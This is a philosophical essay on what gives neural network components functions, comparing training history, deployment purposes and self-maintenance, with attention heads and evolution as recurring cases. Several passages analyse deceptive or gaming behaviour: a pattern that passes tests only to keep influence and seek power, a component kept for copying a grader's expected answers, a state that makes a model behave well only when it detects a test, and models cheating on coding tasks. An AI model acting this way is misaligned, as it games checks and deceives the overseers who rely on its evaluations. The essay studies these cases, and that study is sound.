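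Mallen and Shlegeris disagree with Turner mainly about how much to expect general motivations of this kind. They argue that a general motivation can earn reward in every new environment, while a narrow one gains strength only where it applies, so the general motivation should gain more influence if training is varied enough. Turner would reply that reward can't strengthen a motivation that isn't yet affecting behaviour. Mallen and Shlegeris accept that the order of learning may matter. For example, if training penalises an exploit early on, the AI may never try a subtler version that would have worked. They concede that their model is of little help in such cases. Their model also doesn't cover how an AI might change its motivations by reflecting on them.

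The etiological account is closer to Turner here, because a function depends on what a component did during training, not on how well it would have done. The behavioural selection model covers patterns that training might favour, including ones that never arise. It also shows how a pattern's aim can differ from its function. Suppose training produced a pattern that sought long-term power and passed tests only to keep its influence. Training would have kept it for passing tests, because power it had not yet gained could not have earned reward. Its proper function would be to pass tests, and it could perform that function perfectly until an opportunity for power came.

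## Functions from design and use, and systems without a training history

People judge a chatbot by what they use it for. When it tells somebody to take the wrong dose of a medicine, they complain that it failed to give a correct answer, not that it predicted text badly. This suggests an alternative to the view that training gives components their functions. AI systems are artifacts, and on the alternative view their functions come from people, as a can opener's does.

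### Artifacts and their makers

Philosophers usually define an artifact as something people make intentionally for a purpose. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists software among the less tangible things that may fit this definition.

It is unclear whose purposes determine an artifact's function. *A Trustworthiness-based Metaphysics of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2025) distinguishes accounts based on designers' intentions from those based on users' practices and goals, an artifact's causal role in a larger system, or its history of selection and use. These accounts can assign different functions to the same artifact. Minoxidil, for example, began as a blood-pressure drug, but most people who buy it now want to regrow their hair. Eaton (2020) argues in *Artifacts and Their Functions* that the common view, that function depends on the maker's intentions, is fatally flawed.

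In *Artifacts and intervention* (2023), Hurshman holds that an artifact's functions are the effects that help its kind persist. If people keep paying for chatbots partly because chatbots flatter them, flattery is one of a chatbot's functions on this theory, whatever the developers intended. Hurshman also thinks the practical purpose of statements about function is to inform how people use a technology and how they intervene when it has effects they don't want.

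Whole AI systems clearly have functions that come from design and use. The functions of their components are harder to account for, because people usually give a part its function by putting it there for a reason. The spring in a ballpoint pen is for retracting the tip because an engineer believed it would do this. Hurshman took up the problem in *Do opaque algorithms have functions?* (2024). As Iwan Williams reports the argument in *Doing without etiological functions in AI metasemantics* (2026), engineers lack the necessary beliefs about how a deep network's components work, because they don't write its internal workings, which emerge in training. The components of opaque networks therefore have no functions that derive from intentions.

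As Williams reports it, the argument depends on the engineers' ignorance, which need not last. Suppose a developer discovers that a model's activations are strong along a certain direction whenever a user asks about explosives, and sets up an alarm that monitors that direction. The developer now has a belief about the direction and uses it. But developers understand and use few components in this way, and it would be odd if a name mover head had no function until researchers found it.

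### Deployment functions

Williams presented his reply to Hurshman at ESPP (2026), the conference of the European Society for Philosophy and Psychology. He argues that people's intentions can give functions to components indirectly, even if nobody knows that the components exist. His definition has two steps:

1. A system has the deployment function of doing G if agents design, deploy or use it to do G.
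2. A component has the deployment function of doing F if it contributes to the system's deployment function G by doing F.

A company that deploys a chatbot to answer factual questions gives it the function of answering them, even if its developers only trained it to predict text. If an attention head copies names and this helps the chatbot answer, then copying names is the head's function.

Williams compares this with ancient Roman concrete, which is unusually durable in seawater. It contains minerals that form tiny, fracture-resistant plates. The Romans could not have conceived of these plates, but they wanted concrete that would survive in the sea, and the plates are part of the reason it did. Williams concludes that the minerals had the function of forming the plates.

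The example supports Williams less than it seems to, because a selected-effects theorist can agree that the minerals had a function. Roman builders presumably kept using the recipe because harbours made with it lasted, so the minerals helped explain why builders kept making concrete that contained them. The two views differ over the first batch anyone ever mixed. On Williams's view, its minerals already had their function if the builder meant the concrete to survive in seawater, whereas on the selected-effects view they were still a lucky accident and had no function yet.

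Williams sets three requirements for an account of function that is meant to explain what states in AI systems represent. It should be normative, meaning that components can malfunction, it should allow for misrepresentation, and it should be relevant to the explanations researchers want. He thinks etiological functions meet the first two requirements and only deployment functions meet all three.

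Williams argues that deployment functions are normative because people's purposes set a standard for the whole system. On this account, if the system is supposed to do G, a component that doesn't make its "characteristic contribution" to G is malfunctioning. Likewise, a component misrepresents something if it is supposed to carry information about it and doesn't. In Cummins's account, by contrast, a component's function can be its contribution to any capacity of the whole system, including one that nobody wants.

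But the definition gives a component a function only if the component contributes to G. Suppose a faulty disk corrupts one copy of a model, so that a name mover head in that copy outputs nothing. If "contributes" refers to the present, the head has no function and so can't be malfunctioning. Cummins's account has the same problem with a diseased heart. The word "characteristic" avoids the problem only by referring to something beyond the head's present condition, either what this head did before the fault, which is a kind of history, or what heads of its type normally do.

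Hughes (2009), in *An artifact is to use*, takes the second option for artifacts and defines malfunction as being unable to perform as well as normal items of the same type. The statistical definition fitted attention heads badly because a head may have no others of its type. It fits a deployed model better, since a company may run thousands of copies, and one can compare the corrupted head with the same head in the other copies. So Williams can account for malfunction without training history if he adds a comparison class. He would have to accept that if the same fault corrupted every copy, the corrupted heads would count as normal.

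### Whether interpretability can ignore training

Williams's case for preferring deployment functions rests on his third requirement. Interpretability researchers, he says, attribute representations to a model in order to predict how it will fail, reduce its bad behaviour and build models that serve people better. These concerns are "largely ahistorical", because researchers want to know how components contribute to the tasks people now use the model for. The abstract for a seminar he gave, Umeå University's *Innehållsbestämning för AI-representationer* (2025), contains a more tentative version of the same claim.

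This reverses his earlier verdict on the pre-trained model that still answered "Warsaw" after Poland had moved its capital. He had counted that answer as a success, but if somebody deploys the model without further training to answer factual questions, the same answer is a failure. The second verdict is surely the one that matters to anyone who relies on the answer.

Researchers still have reason to consider what the model was trained to do. In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) used the training task to predict where language models would go wrong, which they called a teleological approach. They reasoned that a model that has learned to predict internet text should do worse when the right answer is an unlikely piece of text, even on a task where likelihood is irrelevant.

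One test used a simple cipher that moves each letter 13 places along the alphabet, so that "cot" becomes "pbg" and "cat" becomes "png". Decoding is mechanical and works the same way however likely the sentence is. But GPT-4 decoded 51% of messages correctly when the answer was a high-probability sentence, and only 13% when it was a low-probability one.

This might happen if the model's answer is a compromise between the coded letters and what is likely in ordinary text. Suppose the letters favour "cot" over "cat" by 20 to 1. In "the baby slept in a cot", ordinary text also favours "cot", say by 50 to 1, so the combined odds are 1,000 to 1. In "a black cot crossed the road", ordinary text favours "cat" by perhaps 100 to 1, so the combined odds are 5 to 1 in favour of "cat", which is the wrong word.

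Working step by step improves a model's accuracy, but the accuracy still depends on how probable the correct answer is. In *Deciphering the Factors Influencing the Efficacy of Chain-of-Thought*, Prabhakar, Griffiths and McCoy (2024) found that even when GPT-4 wrote out its reasoning, its accuracy varied between 26% and 70% with the probability of the answer. McCoy and colleagues then tested o1, an early model that OpenAI had trained by reinforcement learning to reason before answering. Its accuracy ranged from 47% on the least likely messages to 92% on the most likely. A current model could write a short program to decode the message, so these particular errors may have largely disappeared. Still, people found them in models then in use by asking what training had rewarded.

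So Williams's description of interpretability as largely ahistorical is too strong. His definition still holds, because a fact can explain a failure without determining what counts as one. A mechanic may trace a car's bad brakes to a mistake at the factory, but nothing that happened there gives the brakes the function of stopping the car. In the cipher test, "cat" is an error because the user asked for the message to be decoded. Pre-training explains why the model made that error, but if pre-training also determined what counts as an error, "cat" might not be one.

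### Conflicting users and unwanted behaviour

By Williams's definition, a system has a function for every purpose that somebody designs, deploys or uses it for, and people's purposes conflict. Suppose developers want a model to refuse to write fraudulent emails, and one of its components detects requests for them. A criminal disguises a request, so the component stays inactive and the model writes the email. The component has failed relative to the developers' purpose but not relative to the criminal's, for which it never had a function. This is tolerable as long as one says whose purpose one means.

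It is harder to accept that what a state represents varies with the user. A historian might use a model trained only on text from before 1800 to find out what people then believed, while a student uses it to learn medicine. Suppose one of the model's internal states leads it to recommend bleeding for fever. The historian needs that state to carry information about the physicians of the time, and it does. The student needs information about what cures fever, and by that standard the same state, active in the same way, is wrong. But a driver who navigates today's city by a street map from 1900 gets lost, and her using the map this way doesn't make it a map of today's city.

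One response is that the historian and the student are using different artifacts. *High-Risk AI Systems and the Problem of Identity in the European AI Act* (2026) describes an approach on which artifacts with the same technical function can differ in identity because their social contexts have different expectations and standards. This is a sensible way to regulate a model that does different work in a hospital and in a game, but an interpretability researcher, who has only the weights, can't use it to determine what a state in them is about.

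People's purposes also don't always determine content, even when everyone agrees on them. Suppose everybody uses a chatbot to get the truth, and one of its states is the opinion signal from preference tuning, which usually favours the true answer. The signal may contribute by carrying information about the facts or about the judges' beliefs. If the judges were mistaken, it is in error only on the first description. The definition allows both descriptions, so the disagreement between Millikan and Neander about the frog arises here too.

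The most serious difficulty for the deployment view comes from components that serve behaviour nobody wants. One example is the component that training kept for copying a grader's expected answers. No one designed, deployed or uses the model to cheat on tests, so on this view the component has no function, and no content that depends on one. The same is true of a state that registers whether the model is being tested, if the model behaves well only when that state is active. Researchers would like to be able to say that such a state misrepresented a real task as a test. The etiological view allows this, provided training kept the state for telling the two apart, but the deployment view does not, because it gives the state no function and so no content that could be wrong.

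Williams supported his account partly by appealing to the aims of predicting failures and reducing bad behaviour, so this counts against it by his own third requirement. He could reply that safety researchers sometimes use a model in order to make it cheat, which would give the cheating component a deployment function. But then the testing state would acquire its content only when the researchers arrived, even though it had caused the same trouble before. A better reply is that researchers can describe these components in Cummins's terms, as contributing to cheating, without claiming that they are supposed to do anything. *An Aristotelian ontology of instrumental goals* (2025) describes artefacts in a similar way, as able to malfunction relative to what people intended while still operating according to their actual structure. This accounts for the system's failure but provides no standard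 by which the testing state could be in error.

### Identical weights without the training

A standard objection to theories that make function depend on history uses a case Donald Davidson imagined in 1987. Lightning strikes a swamp and, by chance, assembles an exact duplicate of a living man. The duplicate, Swampman, walks and talks like the original but has no ancestors and no past. So on a selected-effects account his heart isn't for pumping, and on most teleosemantic theories his thoughts aren't about anything.

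A Swamp LLM would be a file of random numbers that happens to match the weights of a trained language model. If each of GPT-2 small's 124 million weights is a 16-bit number, random bits would match them all about once in 10 to the power of 597 million attempts. A file that did match would behave exactly like GPT-2 small. Its name mover heads would copy names, and every ablation and patching experiment would give the same result. On the selected-effects and stabilisation views, none of these heads would have a function, so a head that copied the wrong name would not have failed at anything. On the deployment view, the heads would get functions as soon as somebody used the file to write or answer questions.

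Training history affects what researchers can reasonably expect of a model, even though no experiment on the weights could tell the two models apart. Wang and colleagues tested the name movers on only 15 templates, but they had reason to think that the heads also do something orderly on other text, because training on ordinary text had shaped them. Someone who knew only that a file of weights was random and had passed on the same 15 templates should expect nonsense on other text. Training history is therefore evidence about what a component does, but this doesn't show that functions consist in history.

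A defender of the etiological view can also deny that the case matters. David Papineau compares teleosemantics to the theory that water is H2O, which has to fit the actual world and isn't refuted by an imaginary liquid that behaves like water. Every actual network that predicts text well got its weights from training, from people who built on training, or from people who wrote the weights themselves.

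A second thought experiment is more instructive because it includes training. In Lucky Pre-Training, engineers start with random weights that happen to be the ones training would have produced. They run the whole training program, and the weights end where they started. The loss never fell, so loss change allocation would assign no credit to any component.

Whether training kept these components for their effects depends on what happened during training. Weight decay of 0.1% takes 0.0008 from a weight of 0.8 at every step. If the weight is still 0.8 at the end, the gradient must have restored that amount each time, and it did so because of the weight's effect on the loss. Random batches of data also shift the weights, and the gradient corrects those shifts. The components of the lucky network therefore have functions on the stabilisation view, although training created none of them. This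 view requires a history of maintenance, and a component that arose by luck can have one, just as a mutation can.

Without decay or noise, training would have had nothing to correct in the lucky network. The gradient would have restored any disturbed weight, but no weight was disturbed. A strict historical view then has to treat the network like the Swamp LLM, since nothing in its past depended on what its components did. A view on which the components have functions because the gradient would have restored the weights is no longer strictly historical, since it relies on what would have happened.

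### Accounts that need no selection history

Dong and Piccinini defend a goal-contribution account, on which a part's function is what it regularly contributes to a goal. Maley and Piccinini (2017) set out an earlier version in *A Unified Mechanistic Account of Teleological Functions for Psychology and Neuroscience*. An organism has objective goals such as survival and reproduction, because it would cease to exist, or leave no successors, unless its parts kept contributing to them. A heart's function is to pump because pumping contributes to survival. This doesn't depend on ancestry, so Swampman's heart has that function as soon as he exists.

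To explain malfunction, the account needs a type that the defective part belongs to, and a population in which parts of that type regularly make the contribution. Swampman's heart can malfunction because it counts as a human heart. For a language model, the account also needs a goal. Survival can't be that goal, because a model doesn't have to do anything to keep its weights in existence. Butlin's goals come from reinforcement learning, so they depend on training history, which this account was meant to avoid. Maley and Piccinini let artifacts contribute to the goals of the organisms that make and use them. Applied to a chatbot, this is very close to Williams's view and has the same problem with components that serve no one's goals.

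In his LessWrong post *Teleosemantics & Swampman*, Abram Demski bases purpose on structure rather than history. He starts from the idea that a thing means whatever it has been optimised to reflect, and distinguishes two senses of "optimised". A thing is historically optimised if some past process optimised it. It is structurally optimised if assuming it serves a certain purpose is a good way to predict its features. We can predict many of Swampman's features by assuming they serve ordinary biological purposes well, so in the structural sense his thoughts are optimised and have meaning.

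A drawback of this account is that accidents have meaning too. Somewhere in the universe, atoms of gas have probably drifted for an instant into the shape of "1+1=2". One could object that the hypothesis of purpose predicts gas badly in general. Demski replies that we have to be able to judge things individually, and that the hypothesis predicts this patch of gas at this instant very well. He thinks the choice between the readings depends on which cases one wants to count.

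James Diacoumis, whose comment prompted the post, would exclude the gas by requiring one mechanism that produces the state and another that uses it, though neither needs to have been selected. The gas has neither mechanism, while the early and late layers of a Swamp LLM would qualify. He concedes that without history, there may be several candidates for the mechanism a state is supposed to serve. In GPT-2 small, for example, many later heads can read the same signal, and his account cannot appeal to past selection to identify which one explains why the signal is there.

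Demski's other reply to the Swampman problem is that Swampman's brain quickly begins to optimise his thoughts as he looks around. This reply wouldn't work for a Swamp LLM, because using an LLM doesn't change its weights.

Demski doesn't say how a structurally optimised part could malfunction, and one reply to his post remarks that purely structural accounts of what a thing is supposed to do have proved hard to construct. One could define a part's function as the simplest adequate prediction of its behaviour. Suppose a head copies the right name in 990 of 1,000 sentences. "It copies the right name" is a short hypothesis, but listing the ten exceptions takes about 78 more bits. If the exceptions have nothing in common, no shorter description exists, and they count as errors. If all ten contain hyphenated names, "it copies the right name unless the name has a hyphen" probably takes fewer than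 78 extra bits and predicts everything, so the failures become part of the head's function. This approach has to assume a measure of simplicity, and it tends not to count systematic failures as errors, though these are often the ones engineers most want to call failures.

*autonomy as taking responsibility for reference maintenance*, another LessWrong essay, suggests a different source for the standard. Many artefacts contain mechanisms that compensate for disturbances to keep something constant, and whatever they keep constant defines what counts as broken, even if no designer had it in mind. GPT-2 small is an imperfect example. Its backup heads restore the right name when the name movers are removed, but part of that self-repair comes from the fixed rescaling step, which would compensate in the same way for the loss of a useless signal. A marble in a bowl also rolls back to the bottom when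 pushed, though it isn't for anything. The suggestion needs a way to separate mechanisms that are there to compensate from those that merely do, and selection history is the obvious candidate.

### Copied, merged, distilled and compiled networks

Nobody will ever meet a Swamp LLM, but many networks in use have weights that no training run produced in the ordinary way.

The simplest example of a system without a training history is a copy. Anyone who downloads an open model gets a file that was never itself trained. The selected-effects account can handle this case because Millikan's definition was made for copies, and an attention head in the downloaded model exists partly because the original head copied names. On the deployment view, the copy's functions depend on how its new owner uses it.

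Engineers make a merged model by combining the weights of several networks, often by averaging them. If a weight is 0.8 in one parent and 0.6 in the other, it is 0.7 in the merged model, a value that no gradient step produced or kept. Merging usually works only if the parents descend from the same pre-trained network, since networks with different random starts may do the same job with different neurons. If both parents inherited a name mover head and training maintained it in each, the merged head can inherit its function, as a child's heart does. An ability that neither parent had would begin as an accident, unless the engineers tested for it. *Model soups* (Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues, 2022) describes a procedure that adds one network at a time to the average and keeps it only if accuracy on a separate set of images doesn't fall. This is selection in the strict sense because some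 candidates are rejected, but it tests whole networks and not their parts.

Distillation trains a small network, the student, to reproduce the output probabilities of a larger one, the teacher. *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (Hinton, Vinyals and Dean, 2015) made the method popular. The student's components get their functions from its own training, not from the teacher, and a student may do the same job with quite different parts. Training rewards the student for agreeing with the teacher, even when the teacher is wrong. This again raises the question of whether the function is to track the truth or the judge's opinion, with the teacher network now as the judge. People who use the student to answer questions still give it the deployment function of answering them correctly.

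Compiled networks are not trained. Lindner, Kramár and colleagues (2023) built Tracr, a compiler that turns short human-written programs into the weights of a transformer. Here the engineer does have beliefs about what the parts are for, so Hurshman's argument doesn't apply, except perhaps to details that the compiler sets without the engineer's knowledge. A selected-effects theorist can say that the parts have derived functions, which come from the purposes of the person who wrote the program.

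| Network | Functions of its components on the selected-effects or stabilisation view | Deployment functions of its components |
|---|---|---|
| Swamp LLM | None until somebody trains it | From the first use |
| Lucky Pre-Training | Yes, if training had disturbances to correct | From design and use |
| Exact copy | Inherited from the original | From the new owner's use |
| Merged model | Inherited where the parents shared the component | From design and use |
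| Distilled student | New ones, from matching the teacher | From design and use |
| Compiled network | Derived from the engineer's purposes | From the engineer's design and later use |

On a purely structural account, any two networks with the same weights would have the same functions, so the table would not need these distinctions.

### Rival answers or different questions

A component can have functions from more than one source. PhilEvents' *CFA*, the call for abstracts for a workshop in Copenhagen in November 2026, lists training history, causal role and people's intentions as possible grounds for components' functions. Training may have kept a direction because it helps to predict slang, and a company may now use that direction to guess which customers are teenagers. Its role in predicting slang would explain why it is in the network, but not what the company relies on it for. In *A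 Dual-Aspect Theory of Artifact Function*, Artiga goes further and proposes a single theory on which an artifact's function depends on intentional and reproductive aspects together.

If a state can have only one content, the views compete over what it is. The state behind the pre-trained model's answer "Warsaw" is correct by the standard of its training and mistaken by the standard of its use. One can accept both verdicts by always saying which standard is meant. Williams has good reason to prefer the standard of use where people agree on what they want from the system. But only training history supplies a standard for the testing state or the component that copies a grader's answers, so researchers who refuse to use it can describe these states but can't call them right or wrong.

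Hurshman's idea that statements about function should guide intervention gives a practical reason to keep both standards. If a corrupted model file stops an attention head from copying names, the head has failed by both standards, and restoring the file will fix it. When GPT-4 turned "cot" into "cat", it failed its user, but the parts that favour likely words were doing what training had kept them for. Restoring the file would not have helped, because every copy of the model favoured likely words in the same way.

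## How learned systems differ from evolved ones

On the stabilisation view, an attention head, like a heart, can have a function because feedback on what it did explains why it is there. But training differs from evolution in ways that might undermine the comparison. A difference matters to function if it changes the explanation of why a part is there or what would count as its failure.

### Who sets the standard

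People choose the loss that training reduces, and they choose it for their own purposes. In this respect training is more like breeding than natural selection, in which nobody decided to judge organisms by how many offspring they leave. García-Valdecasas and Deacon point out that a breeder's goal determines which traits count as useful, whereas an ecosystem has no goal. Alfred Russel Wallace complained to Darwin in 1866 that comparing natural selection to breeding made it sound as if nature actively chose.

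On the selected-effects account, a component's function depends on the effect for which training kept it, not only on what the engineers wanted. Suppose a breeder who wants warm wool keeps the sheep with the heaviest fleeces. Some fleeces are heavy because they are greasy, so the flock becomes greasier. The breeder's goal explains why the breeder selected for weight, but the grease spread because it added weight, not because it kept anyone warm, so its function is to add weight. Likewise, the engineers' purposes explain why training used a certain loss, and a component's effect on that loss explains why training kept it. If a bug had replaced the loss with a different one, the components would have functions relative to the loss the program actually used.

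A learned component's function can also depend on the engineers. Millikan allows a thing to derive its function from the device that produced it, and a training program is a device for producing useful models. For most components, this derived function matches the one based on training feedback. The two differ for a component that copies a grader's expected answers, because training kept it for passing tests but the program was supposed to produce a model that writes working code.

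One could object that the faulty grader cancels the derived function, since the training program was no longer working as intended. Garson and Papineau argue similarly that when drugs reinforce connections in the brain by bypassing its normal response to reward, those connections don't derive their functions from the evolved learning mechanism. Roloff replies in *The Indispensability of Relational, Adapted, and Derived Proper Functions* that Millikan requires only roughly the normal process of production, since otherwise a malformed product would have no function to fail at. By this reasoning, the cheating component performs the function it got from feedback but fails to perform the one it derived from the training program.

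### Self-maintenance

Some philosophers think that neither feedback nor design is enough, because a standard has to come from the system itself. Mossio, Saborido and Moreno (2009) base functions on the way organisms keep themselves in existence. A candle flame does this in a simple way. Its heat vaporises wax and draws in oxygen, which keeps it burning. But everything in the flame contributes in the same way, so they don't assign functions to its parts. On their organisational account, a part has a function if and only if:

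1. it helps to maintain the organisation of a system,
2. that organisation produces and maintains the part, and
3. the system produces distinct parts that contribute in different ways.

A heart meets all three conditions. Oxygen meets the first but not the second, because the body doesn't make it. Oxygen is therefore useful to the body but has no function there. The account is attractive mainly because it bases functions on what parts contribute now. An organ that no longer contributes anything has lost its function, regardless of why selection once favoured it.

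A name mover head in a deployed model fails the first two conditions, because copying names doesn't keep the network in existence and running the network doesn't produce or repair the head's weights. *Transforming Agency* (2024) draws a similar conclusion about whole language models, arguing that people maintain them, that they don't risk degrading if they act badly, and that the loss is "completely extrinsic" to their operations.

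The head doesn't help to maintain the training program, which would keep running if the loss stopped falling, though the head arguably helps to maintain itself during training, since its effect on the loss leads the program to preserve it. A better candidate for a self-maintaining system is a company that sells access to the model. The head helps the model answer customers, their payments keep the company going, and the company stores and copies the head's weights. Mossio and colleagues similarly suggest that a heart's noise could have a secondary function because doctors use it in diagnosis, which helps to keep hearts beating. The head could then have a function within the company, but it would lose that function if the company closed, even if someone else kept the weights and ran them.

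Whether this difference matters depends on what functions are supposed to explain. If they are supposed to explain what a system needs in order to continue, most components of networks have none. If they are supposed to explain why a part is there and what would count as its failing, feedback can do this without self-maintenance. The organisational account also has trouble with reproductive organs, which don't maintain the animal that has them. In *Biological Organization and Cross-Generation Functions* (2011), Mossio and colleagues suggest that these organs maintain a larger system made up of successive generations.

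### Recent selection and frozen weights

GPT-2 small's released weights have not changed since 2019. If functions require recent selection, its heads may seem to be losing theirs.

Schwartz (1999), in *Proper Function and Recent Selection*, shows that requiring recent selection is a problem in biology too. Selection needs heritable differences, and a very useful trait may have stopped varying. Feathers might also persist for a reason other than flight, for example if birds with defective feathers die of cold before they ever try to fly. Biologists would then have to deny that feathers are for flying, or at least admit that they don't know. Schwartz proposes instead that a trait has a function if selection favoured it for some effect at any time in the past, and that effect has recently made an important contribution to survival and reproduction.

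Griffiths's version of the requirement suits frozen weights fairly well. He measures recency by how long a useless trait would take to degenerate, given the rate of mutation. An emu's wings could degenerate because mutations continued after selection for flight had stopped. In the clock-arithmetic network, weight decay would have almost erased an unused weight within 5,000 steps, so the last 5,000 steps of training are recent by this standard. Nothing degenerates after training ends, so the end of training still counts as recent.

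The two proposals disagree about unused abilities. Suppose a company uses a model only to answer the telephone, and one of the model's attention heads closes the tags in web pages. The head keeps its function on Griffiths's account but loses it on Schwartz's, if we replace survival and reproduction with whatever keeps the model in use. Schwartz's answer is more useful to an engineer who wants to know which heads the company could remove. Griffiths's answer better explains why the head is there, and is consistent with the head still working if somebody gave it a web page.

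### Families of models

Selection may continue among models after it has stopped within each one. In *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025) examined 1.86 million models on the sharing platform Hugging Face, many of which developers had made by training an earlier model further. Related models resembled each other, but two models with the same parent were on average more alike than a parent and its child, the opposite of what one would expect in ordinary asexual reproduction. Laufer and colleagues infer that models change quickly and tend to change in the same direction. They compared descriptions of the models, such as licences and languages, so their results provide little evidence about heads and circuits.

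When developers continue training a model, the child model starts with the parent's weights. An attention head in the child can therefore inherit its function from the parent's head, and the new training may maintain that function, change it or let it decay. *Attesting Model Lineage by Consisted Knowledge Evolution with Fine-Tuning Trajectory* (2026) reports that a measure of relatedness fell steadily with each further round of training.

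Choosing which models to release is selection in the strict sense, but it acts on whole models. *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (2026) analyses the simplest case, in which two lineages never change their behaviour and only their shares of the population change. Suppose one model cheats on 10% of coding tasks and another on 2%, and each does half the work. If developers then give the second model 90% of the work, the average cheating rate falls from 6% to 2.8%, though neither model has changed. Such a choice can favour a component only if the candidates differ in it, so if every candidate has the same name mover heads, the choice can't explain why those heads persist.

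A model can also descend from another by training on text the other produced. Gilestro (2026), in *The evolution of sex for artificial intelligence*, shows that a simple learner trained on samples of its parent's output follows the same equations as a small population whose genes drift at random. Rare items tend to disappear first because a sample is more likely to miss them. A word that makes up one in 10,000 words of a text will be missing from about 37% of random samples of 10,000 words. Adding real data counteracts the loss, and in Gilestro's model the effect depends on the number of real examples rather than their share. When real examples are a small minority, m of them per generation preserve a fraction 2m/(2m + 1) of the original diversity, so one example preserves two thirds and ten preserve 95%.

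Drift alone can't give words a function, because words that survive through drift survive by chance, not because of what they do. In *Drift and selection in LLM text ecosystems*, Riis (2026) separates drift from the effect of filtering which text gets published. If people publish only code that passes its tests, and later models learn from that code, a way of writing code can spread across generations of models because it works, and can therefore have a function. The components that produce it may be quite different in each new model, and they get their functions from that model's own training.

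*Self-Replicating Language Models* (2026) describes a case closer to biological descent, in which language models copy themselves with occasional errors that later copies inherit. The first model copied itself too accurately to show whether selection could improve it, so the researchers deliberately built a poor copier and let it evolve in a population. If its descendants copied better, their parts could have functions even on the strictest selected-effects account.

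### States formed within a conversation

Training builds networks that adapt to the text they are given, much as evolution built brains that learn. Given "Greece: Athens" and "Italy: Rome", a language model may form a state that makes it answer later countries with their capitals. The model's weights don't change, so feedback can't have preserved this state because of its effects, and the state doesn't have a function of its own in the way an attention head does.

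Millikan's theory was made for such cases. Roloff explains it in steps. Some mechanisms have a relational function, which is to produce something that stands in a certain relation to the circumstances. A bee that has found nectar performs a dance, and the mechanism behind the dance has the function of making it correspond to wherever the nectar is. If the nectar is to the southeast, the mechanism should produce a dance that sends other bees southeast. No bee need ever have performed that exact dance before. The dance gets its function from the mechanism, provided that:

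1. the mechanism has both the function of producing the dance and the function of directing other bees,
2. it directs them by first producing the dance, and
3. it produced the dance in roughly the way that explains its past successes.

| | Bee | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| Producer | The mechanism behind the dance | Heads that encode the task |
| Relational function | Match the dance to the nectar's location | Match the state to the rule behind the examples |
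| Present circumstances | Nectar to the southeast | Countries paired with capitals |
| Derived function of the product | Send bees southeast | Make later layers output capitals |

Roloff stresses that a producer without a function can't pass one on, so the argument needs evidence that training kept some components for adapting to examples. Yin and Steinhardt found that removing the heads that encode tasks damaged learning from examples much more than removing induction heads did, especially in larger models. This shows what the task-encoding heads contribute. Training plausibly kept them for that contribution, because ordinary text contains many lists and tables whose later entries follow the pattern of the earlier ones. Şahin and colleagues' model got no credit for copying but still learned from examples, so copying can't be the whole explanation. A direct test would withhold credit for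 predicting words that only the earlier examples make predictable.

A state with a derived function can also be mistaken. Athens and Rome are both the capitals and the largest cities of their countries, so the two examples fit two rules, which give different answers for Australia. In training, a state lowered the loss by matching the rule that the rest of the list followed. If the user is listing capitals, a state that leads to "Sydney" is therefore mistaken, even though it fits both examples.

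Benoit Dherin and colleagues at Google showed mathematically in 2025 that, in a simplified transformer layer, examples in the prompt have the same effect as a change in weights. Suppose a weight of 3 multiplies an input of 2 to give 6, and earlier text raises the input to 4, so that the output is 12. Raising the weight to 6 and leaving the input at 2 would give the same output. This could be taken as evidence that the model really does learn from the examples, but it doesn't give the resulting state a function of its own. The equivalent weight change depends on the word the layer is processing, and no feedback on the answer produces or preserves it.

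Dalla Riva proves that examples in the prompt can't enable a model with frozen weights to distinguish differences in the world that it couldn't already distinguish. Similarly, a chameleon can match a new background only with colours its skin can produce. Dalla Riva's result fits the idea that the novelty comes from the circumstances and the function comes from a mechanism that training has already built.

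### Training records as historical evidence

Biologists usually have to infer what selection favoured. Schwartz gives the example of Syk, a gene that researchers studied for its role in immune cells. When they bred mice without it, most of the mice died before or just after birth, apparently because the gene also affects how blood vessels develop. Selection may therefore maintain the gene for its effect on blood vessels, even though it also matters for immunity. Removing the gene can't show which effect selection favoured, because it removes both.

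Researchers can change a network's training history. If they save the starting weights, the order of the data and copies of the network during training, they can return to any saved point and continue with one thing changed. Withholding credit for copying left the heads and their possible effects in place and removed only one reason to keep them, which nobody can do for Syk. Biologists can rerun evolution to some extent in bacteria, by freezing samples and restarting from them, but not in animals with hearts.

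A trained component's history also explains it more directly than an evolved trait's history does. Rama (2024), in *The Phylogeny Fallacy and Teleosemantics*, argues that philosophers wrongly use natural selection to explain the traits of individuals. On this view, selection explains how a population changed, but explaining how a particular animal came to have its eye requires an account of its development. Whether or not this objection succeeds in biology, it has much less force against training, because the steps that gave an attention head its function also built that head.

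These advantages are greatest for small networks. Rerunning the training of a leading model would be extremely expensive, and usually only its developer has the records. The result of a rerun may also depend on its starting point.

### What human evolution predicts about AI

Natural selection favoured human genes for their effect on reproduction, yet people use contraception and eat more ice cream than is good for them. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares take this as evidence that AI systems trained to do one thing will end up pursuing another. The AI researcher Quintin Pope objected to the argument in two essays in 2023.

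Pope mainly objects that evolution never adjusted anyone's values directly. It shaped genes that build a brain with a reward system, and people get their values by learning during their lives. Gradient descent changes the network's own weights, so Pope compares it to learning rather than evolution. On this comparison, someone who comes to like ice cream because eating it is rewarding has learned exactly what the reward reinforced.

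He also argues that a person born today and one born 50,000 years ago are more like two networks trained on different data than like one network that behaves well in training and badly afterwards. It isn't surprising, then, that the two people want different things.

Defenders of the analogy can reply that the reward system did move from one environment to another. Evolution shaped it where sugar was scarce, and it responds to sugar in much the same way now that sugar is plentiful. Developers who choose a grader are in a similar position to evolution, because the grader rewards something that correlates with what they want. If so, Pope's comparison with learning moves the problem from the network to the grader.

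Learned systems may also differ from evolved ones in how suddenly their abilities improve. Yudkowsky and Soares expect AI abilities to improve suddenly, as human abilities did, and expect that whatever had kept the systems' behaviour acceptable will then stop working. Pope attributes the sudden human improvement to culture. Most of what an animal learned used to die with it, and culture let humans pass much more of their knowledge on. Pope argues that training has no such loss to eliminate, since each step builds on the last. One reply is that models do lose what they learn in a conversation when it ends. Systems that kept and shared this knowledge could improve quickly for much the same reason that humans did, though this wouldn't show that their aims would change as well.

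Jacob Cannell disputes the premise of the analogy, arguing that humans have done extremely well by evolution's standard, since more than eight billion of them are alive. But the argument was about what people want, and a species can leave many descendants without its members aiming to.

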